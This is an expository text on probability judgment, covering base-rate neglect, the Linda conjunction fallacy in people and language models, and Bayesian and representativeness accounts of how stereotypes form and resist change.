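Evidence about machines on this kind of problem is thinner and comes mainly from older models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a collection of bias tasks. The judgement tasks include base-rate problems, along with anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. Each problem has two versions, one with a feature that tends to mislead people and one without, and the paper measures how far the model's answer moves between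 them on a scale from 0 to 100%. On average, the answers moved down by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen.

Those averages combine all four kinds of problem, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so the error on base rates could be large even if the average is small. Huang and colleagues also warned the models that mental shortcuts can mislead. This made the models' judgement slightly worse, although similar warnings helped a lot with another bias, the tendency to choose whichever option came first.

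They then ran a form of process test by examining the internal activity of the two open models. They used pairs of prompts, one recommending that the model trust a shortcut and the other that it distrust it. A simple classifier could identify from the internal activity which prompt a model had received, with about 98% accuracy. This alone could mean only that the models register the instruction. But when the researchers altered the activity along the direction that separated the two prompts, biased answers fell by 26–32%, so the direction has some influence on the answers. In Qwen, the adjustment for judgement problems also lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 points.

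A machine version of the 1973 experiment would be simple to run and score. Kahneman and Tversky needed two groups because someone who has judged Jack with 30 engineers in the sample will remember him when the number changes to 70. A language model can answer the two versions in separate sessions, with no memory of the other, so one model can serve as both groups. Its odds that Jack is an engineer should change by a factor of 5.44 between the versions, even when the experiment is combined with the rewording test.

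## The Linda problem, for people and for language models

Someone who ignores the number of engineers in a pool might defend their answer by doubting that the draw was random. The Linda problem removes most of these defences, because the right answer doesn't depend on a base rate or on how well a description fits. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates given this choice, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be right whatever Linda is like, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

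### The conjunction rule

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among women who fit Linda's description, there must therefore be at least as many bank tellers as feminist bank tellers. The general principle is the conjunction rule: two things together are never more probable than either of them alone. With *T* for "bank teller", *F* for "active feminist" and *d* for the description,

$$P(T \text{ and } F\mid d)=P(T\mid d)\times P(F\mid T,d)\le P(T\mid d)$$

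The last factor in the product is the probability that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller. It can't be more than 1, so multiplying by it can't make the result larger. A more suggestive description could raise it to 1, but then the two statements would only be equally probable.

The description can still fit feminist bank tellers much better than it fits bank tellers in general. Suppose a group of women includes 50 bank tellers, 10 of whom are active feminists, and the description fits 5 of the 10 feminists and 2 of the other 40. It then fits 50% of feminist bank tellers but only 14% of all bank tellers (7 out of 50). Someone who compares these percentages will prefer the feminist bank teller, even though 7 bank tellers fit the description and only 5 of them are feminists. A theorist could find a prior that made "librarian" the correct answer for Steve, but no prior could make "feminist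 bank teller" more probable than "bank teller".

### How often people break the rule

In their main study, Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements in a list of eight and asked people to rank all eight by probability. They expected people to notice that one statement contained the other. Hardly anyone did, and training in statistics didn't help, so they tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the relation obvious.

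| Task | Participants | Judged the feminist bank teller more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 undergraduates with no statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose between the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
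| Choose one statement to bet on, for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 social science graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Explaining the rule didn't persuade most people either. Another 58 undergraduates read two arguments, one that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65%. When interviewed afterwards, most people without statistical training didn't really defend their answers. One accepted the rule and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

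Other problems were much more sensitive to format. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of the students. That share fell to 31% when they also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, and to 25% when the question was about numbers of men in a sample of 100. With both changes it was 11%. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that people made fewer errors on the Linda problem when they could discuss it with others.

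### Rival explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought people judged Linda by typicality, which they called the representativeness heuristic. They had a separate group rank the statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85% put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Average rankings for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.98 across the statements.

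Resemblance to a type can't fully explain these errors, though. In another version of the heart attack problem, 58% of people judged it more probable that a randomly chosen Mr F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the second detail was that an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, only 29% made the corresponding error. The problem doesn't describe Mr F.'s personality, so people had nothing to compare with a stereotype. The difference seems to arise because age helps to explain heart attacks.

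A second explanation is that people aren't making an error. Next to "bank teller and feminist", they might read the plain "bank teller" as a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, relays the reply that the plain statement should still be judged more likely, because most bank tellers, even former demonstrators, probably aren't active feminists. That reply is weak because it depends on what people believe about Linda. In the imaginary numbers above, 5 of the 7 bank tellers who fit the description are feminists, and someone who believed this would be right to judge "bank teller and feminist" more likely under the "not a feminist" reading.

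Better evidence comes from people who never saw the two statements side by side. Tversky and Kahneman had different groups rate one version each, after the same filler statement. The average ratings were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" and 4.5 for the feminist bank teller. The first two mean the same thing, so just mentioning feminism made the statement seem more probable. In a separate medical problem, doctors ranked an unlikely symptom as less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one 91% of the time. Afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had taken each symptom to be one among possibly several, so they had not made the error by reading it as the only symptom.

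The third explanation is noise. Fintan Costello, a cognitive scientist, and Paul Watts, a physicist, argue that people do reason by probability theory, but with random error in each estimate. If a feminist bank teller is nearly as probable as a bank teller, errors will often put the two in the wrong order. Purely random, symmetrical errors can do that at most half the time, so a rate of 85% needs something more. The Bayesian sampler, the theory that people imagine a few cases and temper the count with a mild prior, could provide it if people imagine fewer cases for more complicated statements. Say the true probabilities are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for both, and someone imagines ten cases for the simple statement and four for the combined one. With β = 1 the average estimates are

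$$\frac{10\times 0.05+1}{10+2}=12.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4\times 0.04+1}{4+2}\approx 19.3\%$$

So a judge who samples fairly and uses the same formula for both judgments can still get the order wrong on average. This doesn't as easily explain why it matters whether the man over 55 is Mr F. or Mr G.

### The replication with 1,032 people

The dispute about wording led Daniel Kahneman and a critic, Ralph Hertwig, to design three experiments together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig suspected that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering everyone in either group, as in "friends and colleagues". If so, changing the phrase to "bank tellers and are feminists" should remove the effect. The results were mixed.

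*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the design with 1,032 people online. Each person answered one version of the question, for 100 people like Linda and for 100 people like James. James grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Linda | James |
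|---|---|---|
| Likely group (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely group (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, worded with "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, worded with "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the estimate for feminist bank tellers was almost double the estimate for bank tellers, and the wording of "and" made no difference, which counts against Hertwig's explanation. Asking for numbers of people therefore doesn't remove the effect by itself, which seems to contradict the result of the heart attack problem. The likely reason is that each student in the heart attack problem answered both questions, so thinking about actual men could reveal that one group was inside the other. In the replication, each person saw only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves and the effect exists only in the averages.

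The effect did not appear for James. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that people found him a less typical artist than Linda was a typical feminist, which fits an explanation by typicality. On average, participants also estimated that bank tellers make up 21% of American women, 10% of men and 9% of people. Unless they misread the questions, this is impossible, because the share of all people must lie between the shares of women and men. Such careless estimates give the noise account some support.

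### Rewriting Linda for language models

A language model's training text very probably included the Linda problem and its answer. For *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) therefore generated new problems and compared models' answers to pairs of versions that had the same logic but different wording. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all now several generations old. Tokens are the pieces of text, roughly words or parts of words, that a model processes. A model has "token bias" if changing words that don't affect the logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction.

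One experiment varied how well the extra detail fitted the person. In one problem, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about preserving Pacific Islander culture, and the model is asked whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation organisations. A second version replaces those organisations with learning the ukulele. In 360 of 400 such pairs, GPT-4o answered correctly only when the detail was irrelevant, and in 5 only when it fitted. With three worked examples in the prompt, it made almost no mistakes on either version.

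Another experiment used 500 problems, each following a worked example. The example was either the original Linda problem or a replacement about Bob. To analyse the pairs, Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where the model was right both times or wrong both times. If the change makes no difference, the remaining pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. Let *a* be the number of pairs that the model got right only with the original and *b* the number it got right only with the rewritten version. The test statistic is

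$$z=\frac{b-a}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. GPT-4 Turbo had *a* = 110 and *b* = 13, so *z* is −97/√123, or about −8.7. Accuracy dropped significantly with Bob in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. One exception was GPT-4o when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, where the split was 14 to 18.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models mostly relied on superficial patterns and were, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "not yet genuine reasoners". The Bob experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the example changes more than Linda's name. Bob is an environmentalist, the job in question is at a renewable energy company, which suits him, and the two answers are in the opposite order. A model could do worse after this example because of the order, or because the fitting job makes the example less instructive,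 without having learned anything special about the name "Linda".

In *Meaningless is better*, Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) replaced the suggestive words in a problem with codes, so that "artist" became "b321". The original problem describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in a café, and asks whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. With the codes, models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, made fewer conjunction errors. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced errors. The models could evidently follow the logic at least some of the time, but the content of the story interfered.

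### Newer models

More recent models do better on average, but not all of them are reliable. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5 violated the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgements and people did so in 58.5%.

Jhang wrote 20 new character sketches, such as one of Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a list of the birds he has seen. The models estimated the probability of an unlikely statement (he drives a long-haul truck) and of the same statement with a fitting detail added (he also belongs to a birdwatching club), either in separate sessions or in a single answer. Even in separate sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high reasoning setting gave the combined statement a lower average estimate than the unlikely statement alone, as the rule requires,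 though their estimates for individual items may still have violated it.

Asking about the statements separately made the combined statement look relatively better, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 3.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. So these models also benefit a little from seeing the statements together. On base-rate problems that stated all the numbers, the same models' answers changed with the base rate almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

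Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, got a very different result from Jev 1.13.0, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text. It answered the original conjunction problem correctly all 500 times. They then gave it an edited version 500 times, again about a person with a particular job who might also belong to an activist group, and it was wrong every time, with an average confidence of about 95%.

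They then tested Jev on 30 new scenarios. It was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses, always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. In two scenarios its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which answer came first.

### Does failing a reworded problem show pattern matching?

A model that fails when the wording changes is not necessarily just matching patterns, because people fail this test too. Jiang and colleagues define a capable reasoner as one that reaches the same conclusion however a problem is worded, and they compare models with that ideal, not with people. By that standard, most of Tversky and Kahneman's students were not genuine reasoners. Their error rate on the heart attack problem varied between 11% and 65% when the problem was changed in ways that left its logic the same. The models' errors in the Kai experiment even look rather human, since people also go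 wrong when the added detail fits the person.

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how strongly a failure counts as evidence. Suppose a pure pattern matcher would get 90% of new Linda problems wrong, and a reasoner about as fallible as people would get 60% wrong. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which moves even odds to only 3 to 2 in favor of pattern matching. Failures on many different problems are much stronger evidence together, but 500 wrong answers to one prompt count as closer to one failure than to 500. Jev's results on 30 scenarios are therefore more informative than its 100% error rate on the edited problem.

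Success on the famous version tells us even less, because a system can pass either by memorising the answer or by understanding the rule. The contrast between Jev's two sets of 500 answers does suggest that its success on the original was at least partly due to familiarity, though Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish memorisation. The failure on the edited version also doesn't explain how Jev got eleven unfamiliar scenarios right every time. It might apply the rule when something in the wording prompts it to, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, or it might rely on other cues that happen to give the right answer.

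Where the errors occur can help show their cause. If typicality causes them, they should increase as the added detail fits the person better, even in stories unlike any famous one. If a model relies on memory of the Linda text, its errors should increase as the wording moves away from that text, however well the detail fits. An experiment could vary fit and wording separately. The Bob example changed too many things at once to separate their effects.

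The psychologist Tomer Ullman ran a sharper test in 2023 using false-belief stories, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would think it contained chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that Sam would believe it was full of chocolate. It gave the same kind of answer when Sam couldn't read the label.

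Unlike rewritten versions of the Linda problem, these alterations keep nearly all of the familiar wording but change the correct answer. A pattern matcher should then give the old answer, whereas a careless reasoner would make more varied mistakes, so giving the old answer is stronger evidence of matching. A hurried human reader could also miss the word "transparent", however. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average score.

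Later models did better. Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) used 40 new false-belief tasks. Each came with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task, so one that always gave the usual answer would fail. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%. This removes much of the concern that GPT-4 was just repeating the usual answer, at least on stories of this type, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 worked out its answers.

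### Where human-like errors come from

One explanation for human-like errors is that models learn from text written by people and copy what people do. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested the extent of this copying in economic choices. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 were told about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then strongly preferred Tenits too, although the preference weakened as choosing Tenits became more costly.

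In a second study, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The models then favoured the currency people had chosen. But the choice doesn't show that people liked Tenits, because anyone would take the larger amount.

The models copied the behaviour even when it was called a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them abstracts of three papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The papers estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as a gain. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed in their own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy for language models.

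That conclusion goes beyond what the experiments tested, because the models got the information about human behaviour from the prompt, not from training. In the study with abstracts, the prompt also instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the apparent imitation may just be the result of following that instruction. None of the tasks involved the conjunction rule.

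Imitation could nevertheless explain why a model might solve the famous problem and fail a new one. Text about Linda usually explains the mistake, so a model that copies it will give the textbook answer. Ordinary writing about people often puts typical details together, and a model that has learned these associations may rate the equivalent of the feminist bank teller as more likely in an unfamiliar story. On this view, the model's answer depends on which kind of human text the question resembles.

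The errors arise when someone asks the model which statement is more probable. The model then predicts an answer to that question, and the answer doesn't have to agree with the probabilities the model gives to text. Those probabilities obey the conjunction rule. A language model can't give a higher probability to text that begins "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" than to text that begins "Linda is a bank teller", because all text of the first kind is also text of the second kind.

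Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that larger and newer ones were more rational on questions about beliefs but more like people on questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. On the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 to only one. If copying were the only influence, more capable models should have become more human on both kinds of question.

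Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct answer where there is one. They didn't test either idea, but their results fit the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on problems like Linda's, which have a correct answer.

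## Stereotypes as estimates of probability

People who judged Tom W., Jack and Linda already had some idea of what computer scientists, engineers and feminists are like. Applying Bayes' rule requires expressing that idea as a number, such as the share of engineers who enjoy mathematical puzzles. In 1978 the psychologists McCauley and Stitt proposed that a stereotype is a number of this kind. On their view, "Germans are industrious" means that a German is more likely to be industrious than a person picked at random, not that every German is. Researchers can ask people how much more likely they think it is.

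### Checking four estimates against each other

McCauley and Stitt asked each participant what percentage of Germans are industrious, what percentage of all people are industrious, what percentage of industrious people are German, and what percentage of all people are German. Bayes' rule ties the four answers together:

$$P(\text{industrious}\mid\text{German})=P(\text{industrious})\times\frac{P(\text{German}\mid\text{industrious})}{P(\text{German})}$$

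Suppose someone answers 80%, 45%, 60% and 30%, in that order. The last three answers imply that 45% × 60% / 30% = 90% of Germans are industrious, fairly close to the direct answer of 80%. This is a form of the amount test, since every number comes from the judge.

The same answers can be used to calculate what McCauley and Stitt called the diagnostic ratio, the probability of the trait in the group divided by its probability among all people. Here it is 80/45, or about 1.8. A ratio above 1 means the trait helps distinguish the group. Almost all Germans have two legs, but so does almost everyone else, so the ratio for that trait is about 1 and people don't count it as part of the stereotype.

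The direct answers and the calculated ones correlated at 0.91. Traits that people associate with Germans, such as "nationalistic", had ratios above 1, and others, such as "impulsive", did not.

Psychologists at Michigan State University later repeated the study with eight groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity or profession. Across three studies with 2,652 people, the correlations were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79. In the first of the three, the average diagnostic ratio was 1.18 for stereotypical traits and 0.87 for the others.

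These correlations probably make people look more Bayesian than they are. A correlation only measures whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so someone whose direct answers were always half the calculated ones would score 1. The calculation also includes the overall frequency of the trait, so if people think that kindness is common everywhere and criminality is rare everywhere, the two sets of numbers will correlate even if people have no stereotypes at all. And the 0.80 was computed from 80 pairs of numbers, one for each combination of group and trait rather than for each person, so many individual errors had already cancelled out.

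The method is also unreliable for small groups, because it divides by participants' guesses of the group's share of the population. They mostly guessed that between 1% and 20% of the world's people are lawyers, though the share is only about 0.4% even in the United States. If someone thinks that 40% of people are ambitious and that 5% of ambitious people are lawyers, guessing that 2% of people are lawyers implies that all lawyers are ambitious, while guessing 10% implies that only a fifth are. In the first study, the correlation for lawyers was not significant.

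The expected pattern also didn't appear for Black people. Participants gave higher ratios to traits the researchers had chosen as non-stereotypical, such as "loving" and "mature", than to the stereotypical ones, most of which were insulting. They may have rejected the stereotype, or known it and not wanted to repeat it. The researchers suspected the latter, but a questionnaire on people's motivation to control prejudice didn't predict who showed the pattern.

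Mulwa and Triki (2025), in *Stereotyping as Bayesian Inference among Black Adults in the U.S*, ran a similar study with 870 Black American adults, adding stereotypes about groups such as White people and police officers. The correlation was only 0.34. They give the correlation in the earlier studies as 0.64 rather than 0.8, probably because the two papers computed it differently. The agreement is much weaker than either figure, and they were still investigating why.

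Agreement between the four answers shows that a person's beliefs are coherent, but the beliefs can still be false. The imaginary participant above thinks that 30% of the world's people are German, when the real share is about 1%. Agreement also doesn't show that anyone multiplies probabilities, because a person could read all four answers off one mental picture of the world's population, much as someone can estimate Steve's job from remembered farmers and librarians.

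### How a true difference becomes a false picture

Many stereotypes are neither pure invention nor accurate. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015), in *Stereotypes*, point out that people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% are, and of Floridians as old. They explain such beliefs by Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness, which they turn into a formula. A type *t*, such as "over 65", is representative of a group *G* if it is more common there than in a comparison group, written −*G*:

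$$R(t,G)=\frac{P(t\mid G)}{P(t\mid -G)}$$

This is nearly the diagnostic ratio, with a comparison group in place of all people. If the comparison group is everyone outside *G*, the two ratios always rank types in the same order. The difference is in what people do with them. For McCauley and Stitt the ratio describes a belief. For Bordalo and colleagues it distorts one, because types with a high ratio come to mind most easily and so get too much weight. In one version of the model, people multiply the true share of each type by its ratio raised to a power θ, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%:

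$$P_{\text{pictured}}(t\mid G)=\frac{P(t\mid G)\,R(t,G)^{\theta}}{\sum_s P(s\mid G)\,R(s,G)^{\theta}}$$

When θ = 0, the picture is accurate. The table applies the formula to the 2010 census figures that Bordalo and colleagues use, with two values of θ chosen only for illustration. The US figures include Florida, which makes little difference.

| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Pictured share, θ = 1 | Pictured share, θ = 3 |
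|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

The share of old people in Florida is about four percentage points higher than in the country as a whole. With θ = 3, that difference is enough to make the smallest age group look like the largest. Bordalo and colleagues say such stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate a real difference. The distortion is worst when groups are similar, because the types that distinguish them are then often rare in both.

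The stereotype also depends on the comparison group. If 2% of people elsewhere have red hair, the ratio for the Irish is 5, and with θ = 1 the share of Irish people imagined to have red hair rises from 10% to about 38%. Red hair doesn't distinguish the Irish from the Scots, and Bordalo and colleagues suggest that "Catholic" would be the more natural stereotype in that comparison.

Inaccurate beliefs can still pass McCauley and Stitt's check. Florida has about 6% of the US population. Someone who believes that 36% of Floridians are over 65 is coherent if they also believe that about a sixth of Americans over 65 live in Florida. In fact, about 8% of them do.

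To test whether the comparison group matters, Bordalo and colleagues showed people cartoons of 25 girls next to 25 boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. In the control condition, the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers. In the other condition, the boys wore blue instead of green, so only the girls wore green. The girls' shirts were the same in both conditions, but people in the second were more likely to name a group's less common colour as its most common one (46% against 35%, among 301 participants). All six experiments of this kind found an effect in the predicted direction, but it was significant in only two.

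Beliefs about politics show a similar distortion. One question in a survey of 1,674 people was how relevant it is to moral judgement whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. Conservatives' average answer was 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 6, but people guessed that a typical conservative would answer 3.15. The answers most distinctive of conservatives were low ones, which few conservatives gave. On whether killing can ever be right, the most distinctive answer was also the most common, and the guess was almost exact (2.90 against 2.99).

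The comparison-group model explains base-rate neglect differently from models in which people put too little weight on the prior. Suppose that 5% of people have a disease, and that a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. A negative result should make a person more than 95% confident of being healthy. Someone who ignored the base rate completely would use only the likelihood ratio, 95% to 10%, and conclude that they were about 90% likely to be healthy, so the negative result would make them less confident than they were before the test. In the comparison-group model, people's beliefs move in the right direction but too far, so a negative result can only make them more confident of being healthy. Bordalo and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

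The theory's weak point is the comparison group. Sometimes the question makes the group clear, as when a survey asks about Democrats and Republicans. Otherwise the theorist has to choose one, because Bordalo and colleagues offer no general theory of which group people have in mind. This gives the theorist some of the same freedom that critics object to when Bayesians choose a prior.

### False differences from sensible choices

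Stereotypes can also arise when there is no real difference between the groups. Bai et al. (2022) simulated a newcomer who repeatedly asks members of four groups for help. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the newcomer doesn't know this and wants as much help as possible.

The simulated newcomer starts by treating every rate of helpfulness from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so the expected rate for each group is 50%. If a member of the red group helps, the expected rate for that group rises to 2/3, and after a second success to 3/4, while the other groups stay at 50%. The newcomer chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each group with the probability that it is the best one, given what the newcomer has seen so far. The red group therefore gets most of the later requests, and because 90% of them succeed, the newcomer rarely has a reason to try another group.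 After 40 rounds, it estimates the red group's rate accurately but still underestimates the others.

Bai et al. then had people play the same game in a made-up city with groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Some participants chose whom to approach, and others met ten people from each group at random. The table gives their estimates of how often each group would help, with each participant's groups sorted from most to least favoured.

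| | Most favoured | Next | Next | Least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Chose for themselves | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| Met people at random | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |

Sorting creates some spread by itself, since everyone has a highest and a lowest estimate, so the relevant comparison is between the two lower rows. People who chose for themselves saw much larger differences. In a second experiment with 2,005 people, some participants only watched another participant's sequence of choices and results. Their impressions were at least as unequal as those of the people who had chosen, so the cause was probably the lopsided sample and not a feeling of control.

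The simulated newcomer did not obviously reason badly. It updates by Bayes' rule and has no reason to gather information about groups it doesn't need. If it makes a mistake, it is treating an expected rate of 50% as knowledge about a group when that figure only reflects ignorance. The human participants seem to have drawn stronger conclusions than their evidence supported. They met their least favoured group about five times on average. A judge who started with no opinion and got help four times out of five would estimate 5/7, or 71%, well above 42%.

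### When experience doesn't correct the stereotype

In the game above, people underrated groups they had hardly met. *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning* (Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues, 2024) found that a stereotype can also persist despite plenty of contact. Participants read that Group A came from a wealthy, safe and educated community and Group B from a poor one with a high crime rate. In each of 160 rounds, they then chose between two players, one from each group, and earned a point if the chosen player shared. Each group had four players, who shared 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% of the time, so the groups were equally generous.

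People learned which players were generous. But in a later test they still preferred members of Group A to equally generous members of Group B, although a wrong choice cost them money. A lack of information doesn't explain this well, because exactly one of the two players shared on each round, so seeing what one player did also revealed what the other would have done.

Schultner and colleagues compared several models of how the preference formed. In a simple bookkeeping model, the description sets a prior expectation and experience gradually replaces it. The best-fitting model gave the two groups different priors and different learning rates. A learning rate is the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome that each new outcome closes. If someone expects a player to share half the time and the player shares, a rate of 0.2 raises the expectation to 60%, while a rate of 0.1 raises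 it only to 55%. People started with lower expectations of Group B and then didn't revise them enough. The model with different learning rates also fitted better than the Bayesian alternatives the researchers tried, although a Bayesian who was very sure about Group B would also learn slowly about it.

People who had never read the descriptions, and only watched an earlier participant play, also came to prefer Group A. In another experiment, the researchers told participants that the descriptions were unreliable stereotypes, and the preference remained. The preference disappeared when people had unlimited time to decide how much money to entrust to each player. The amounts then followed the players' actual records and not their group. The choices that showed the bias had a two-second limit, which suggests that time to think lets people use what they have learned about the individual.

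### What happens to exceptions

Stereotypes may resist change partly because of good statistical reasoning. Someone who meets members of a group has to learn about each person and the group at the same time, using the same actions as evidence about both. *Stereotypes as Bayesian Inferences* works out what Bayes' rule implies here and tests the implications in three experiments.

In the first experiment, participants formed impressions of groups faster than impressions of individuals. Suppose a person with no prior opinion sees one action from each of 20 members of a group, and 16 of the actions are kind. The person's estimate of how often the group acts kindly is then 17/22, or 77%, based on 20 observations, while any judgment of one member's character is still a guess from a single action. A firm view of a group can therefore form before a firm view of anyone in it.

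The other experiments dealt with people who contradicted the stereotype. When these people behaved in varied ways, participants attributed the contradiction to individual differences and changed their view of the group less. When the exceptions also belonged to a second, unfamiliar group, participants attributed the unexpected behaviour to that group and kept the original stereotype. Both inferences are reasonable, since the behaviour could have come from either source. But they also mean that a stereotype can change very little despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

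Gershman and Cikara (2022), in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change*, go a step further and let the observer decide who belongs to the group. If an introverted lawyer seems odd enough, people may treat that lawyer as a separate type, and the stereotype of lawyers as extroverts stays as it was. Psychologists call this subtyping. In the model, an observer who has already seen *n* people, all in one group, gives the next person a prior probability of starting a new group:

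$$P(\text{new group})=\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}$$

The constant α sets how readily the observer creates groups. With α = 10, the value used in most of the simulations, and 30 people seen so far, the probability of a new group is 10/40, or 25%. The observer then combines this probability with how well the newcomer's traits fit the existing group.

This explains why the most extreme exceptions don't change stereotypes most. An exception moves the stereotype by roughly its distance from the group's average multiplied by the probability that the observer counts it as a member. Suppose three newcomers are 1, 3 and 8 units from the average and have a 95%, 70% and 5% chance of being counted as members. They would move the stereotype by about 0.95, 2.1 and 0.4 units, so the moderate exception changes it most. Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson found this pattern in experiments.

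The model reproduces several other findings about exceptions. Contrary traits change a stereotype more when they are spread over several people than when one person has them all, because a person with one odd trait still looks like a member of the group. This is consistent with the finding about varied behaviour, since several mild exceptions can all point the same way. An irrelevant detail about an exception can also make the stereotype change less. People who read about an introverted lawyer revised their view of lawyers less if they also learned the size of the lawyer's firm, which made the lawyer more distinctive.

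People revise their stereotypes more in response to an exception when they are mentally busy, because setting someone apart as a special case takes effort. Gershman and Cikara represent mental load as a lower α, which makes the observer less willing to create new groups. However, the load experiments don't measure α, and Gershman and Cikara compared only the direction of effects, without fitting the model to data. Their simulations show that one set of assumptions could produce all these findings, but don't establish that it does.

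People may place exceptions in a subgroup, such as introverted lawyers within lawyers, instead of setting them apart, and the stereotype of the whole group then shifts. The comparison-group model implies more abrupt change. In an earlier version of the model, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2014) assumed that only the most distinctive types come to mind. Contrary evidence then has little effect until it changes which type is most distinctive. When that happens, a new stereotype replaces the old one and people reinterpret facts they already knew.

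### Illusory correlation in people

In 1976 David Hamilton and Robert Gifford described illusory correlation, in which people link rare behaviour with a rarely seen group even when the two are unrelated. A typical experiment has 26 statements about members of a large group, 18 good and 8 bad, and 13 about members of a small group, 9 good and 4 bad. The proportion of good behaviour is 69% in both, but people tend to think worse of the small group. The usual explanation is that a rare act by a member of a rare group is doubly unusual and therefore easy to remember.

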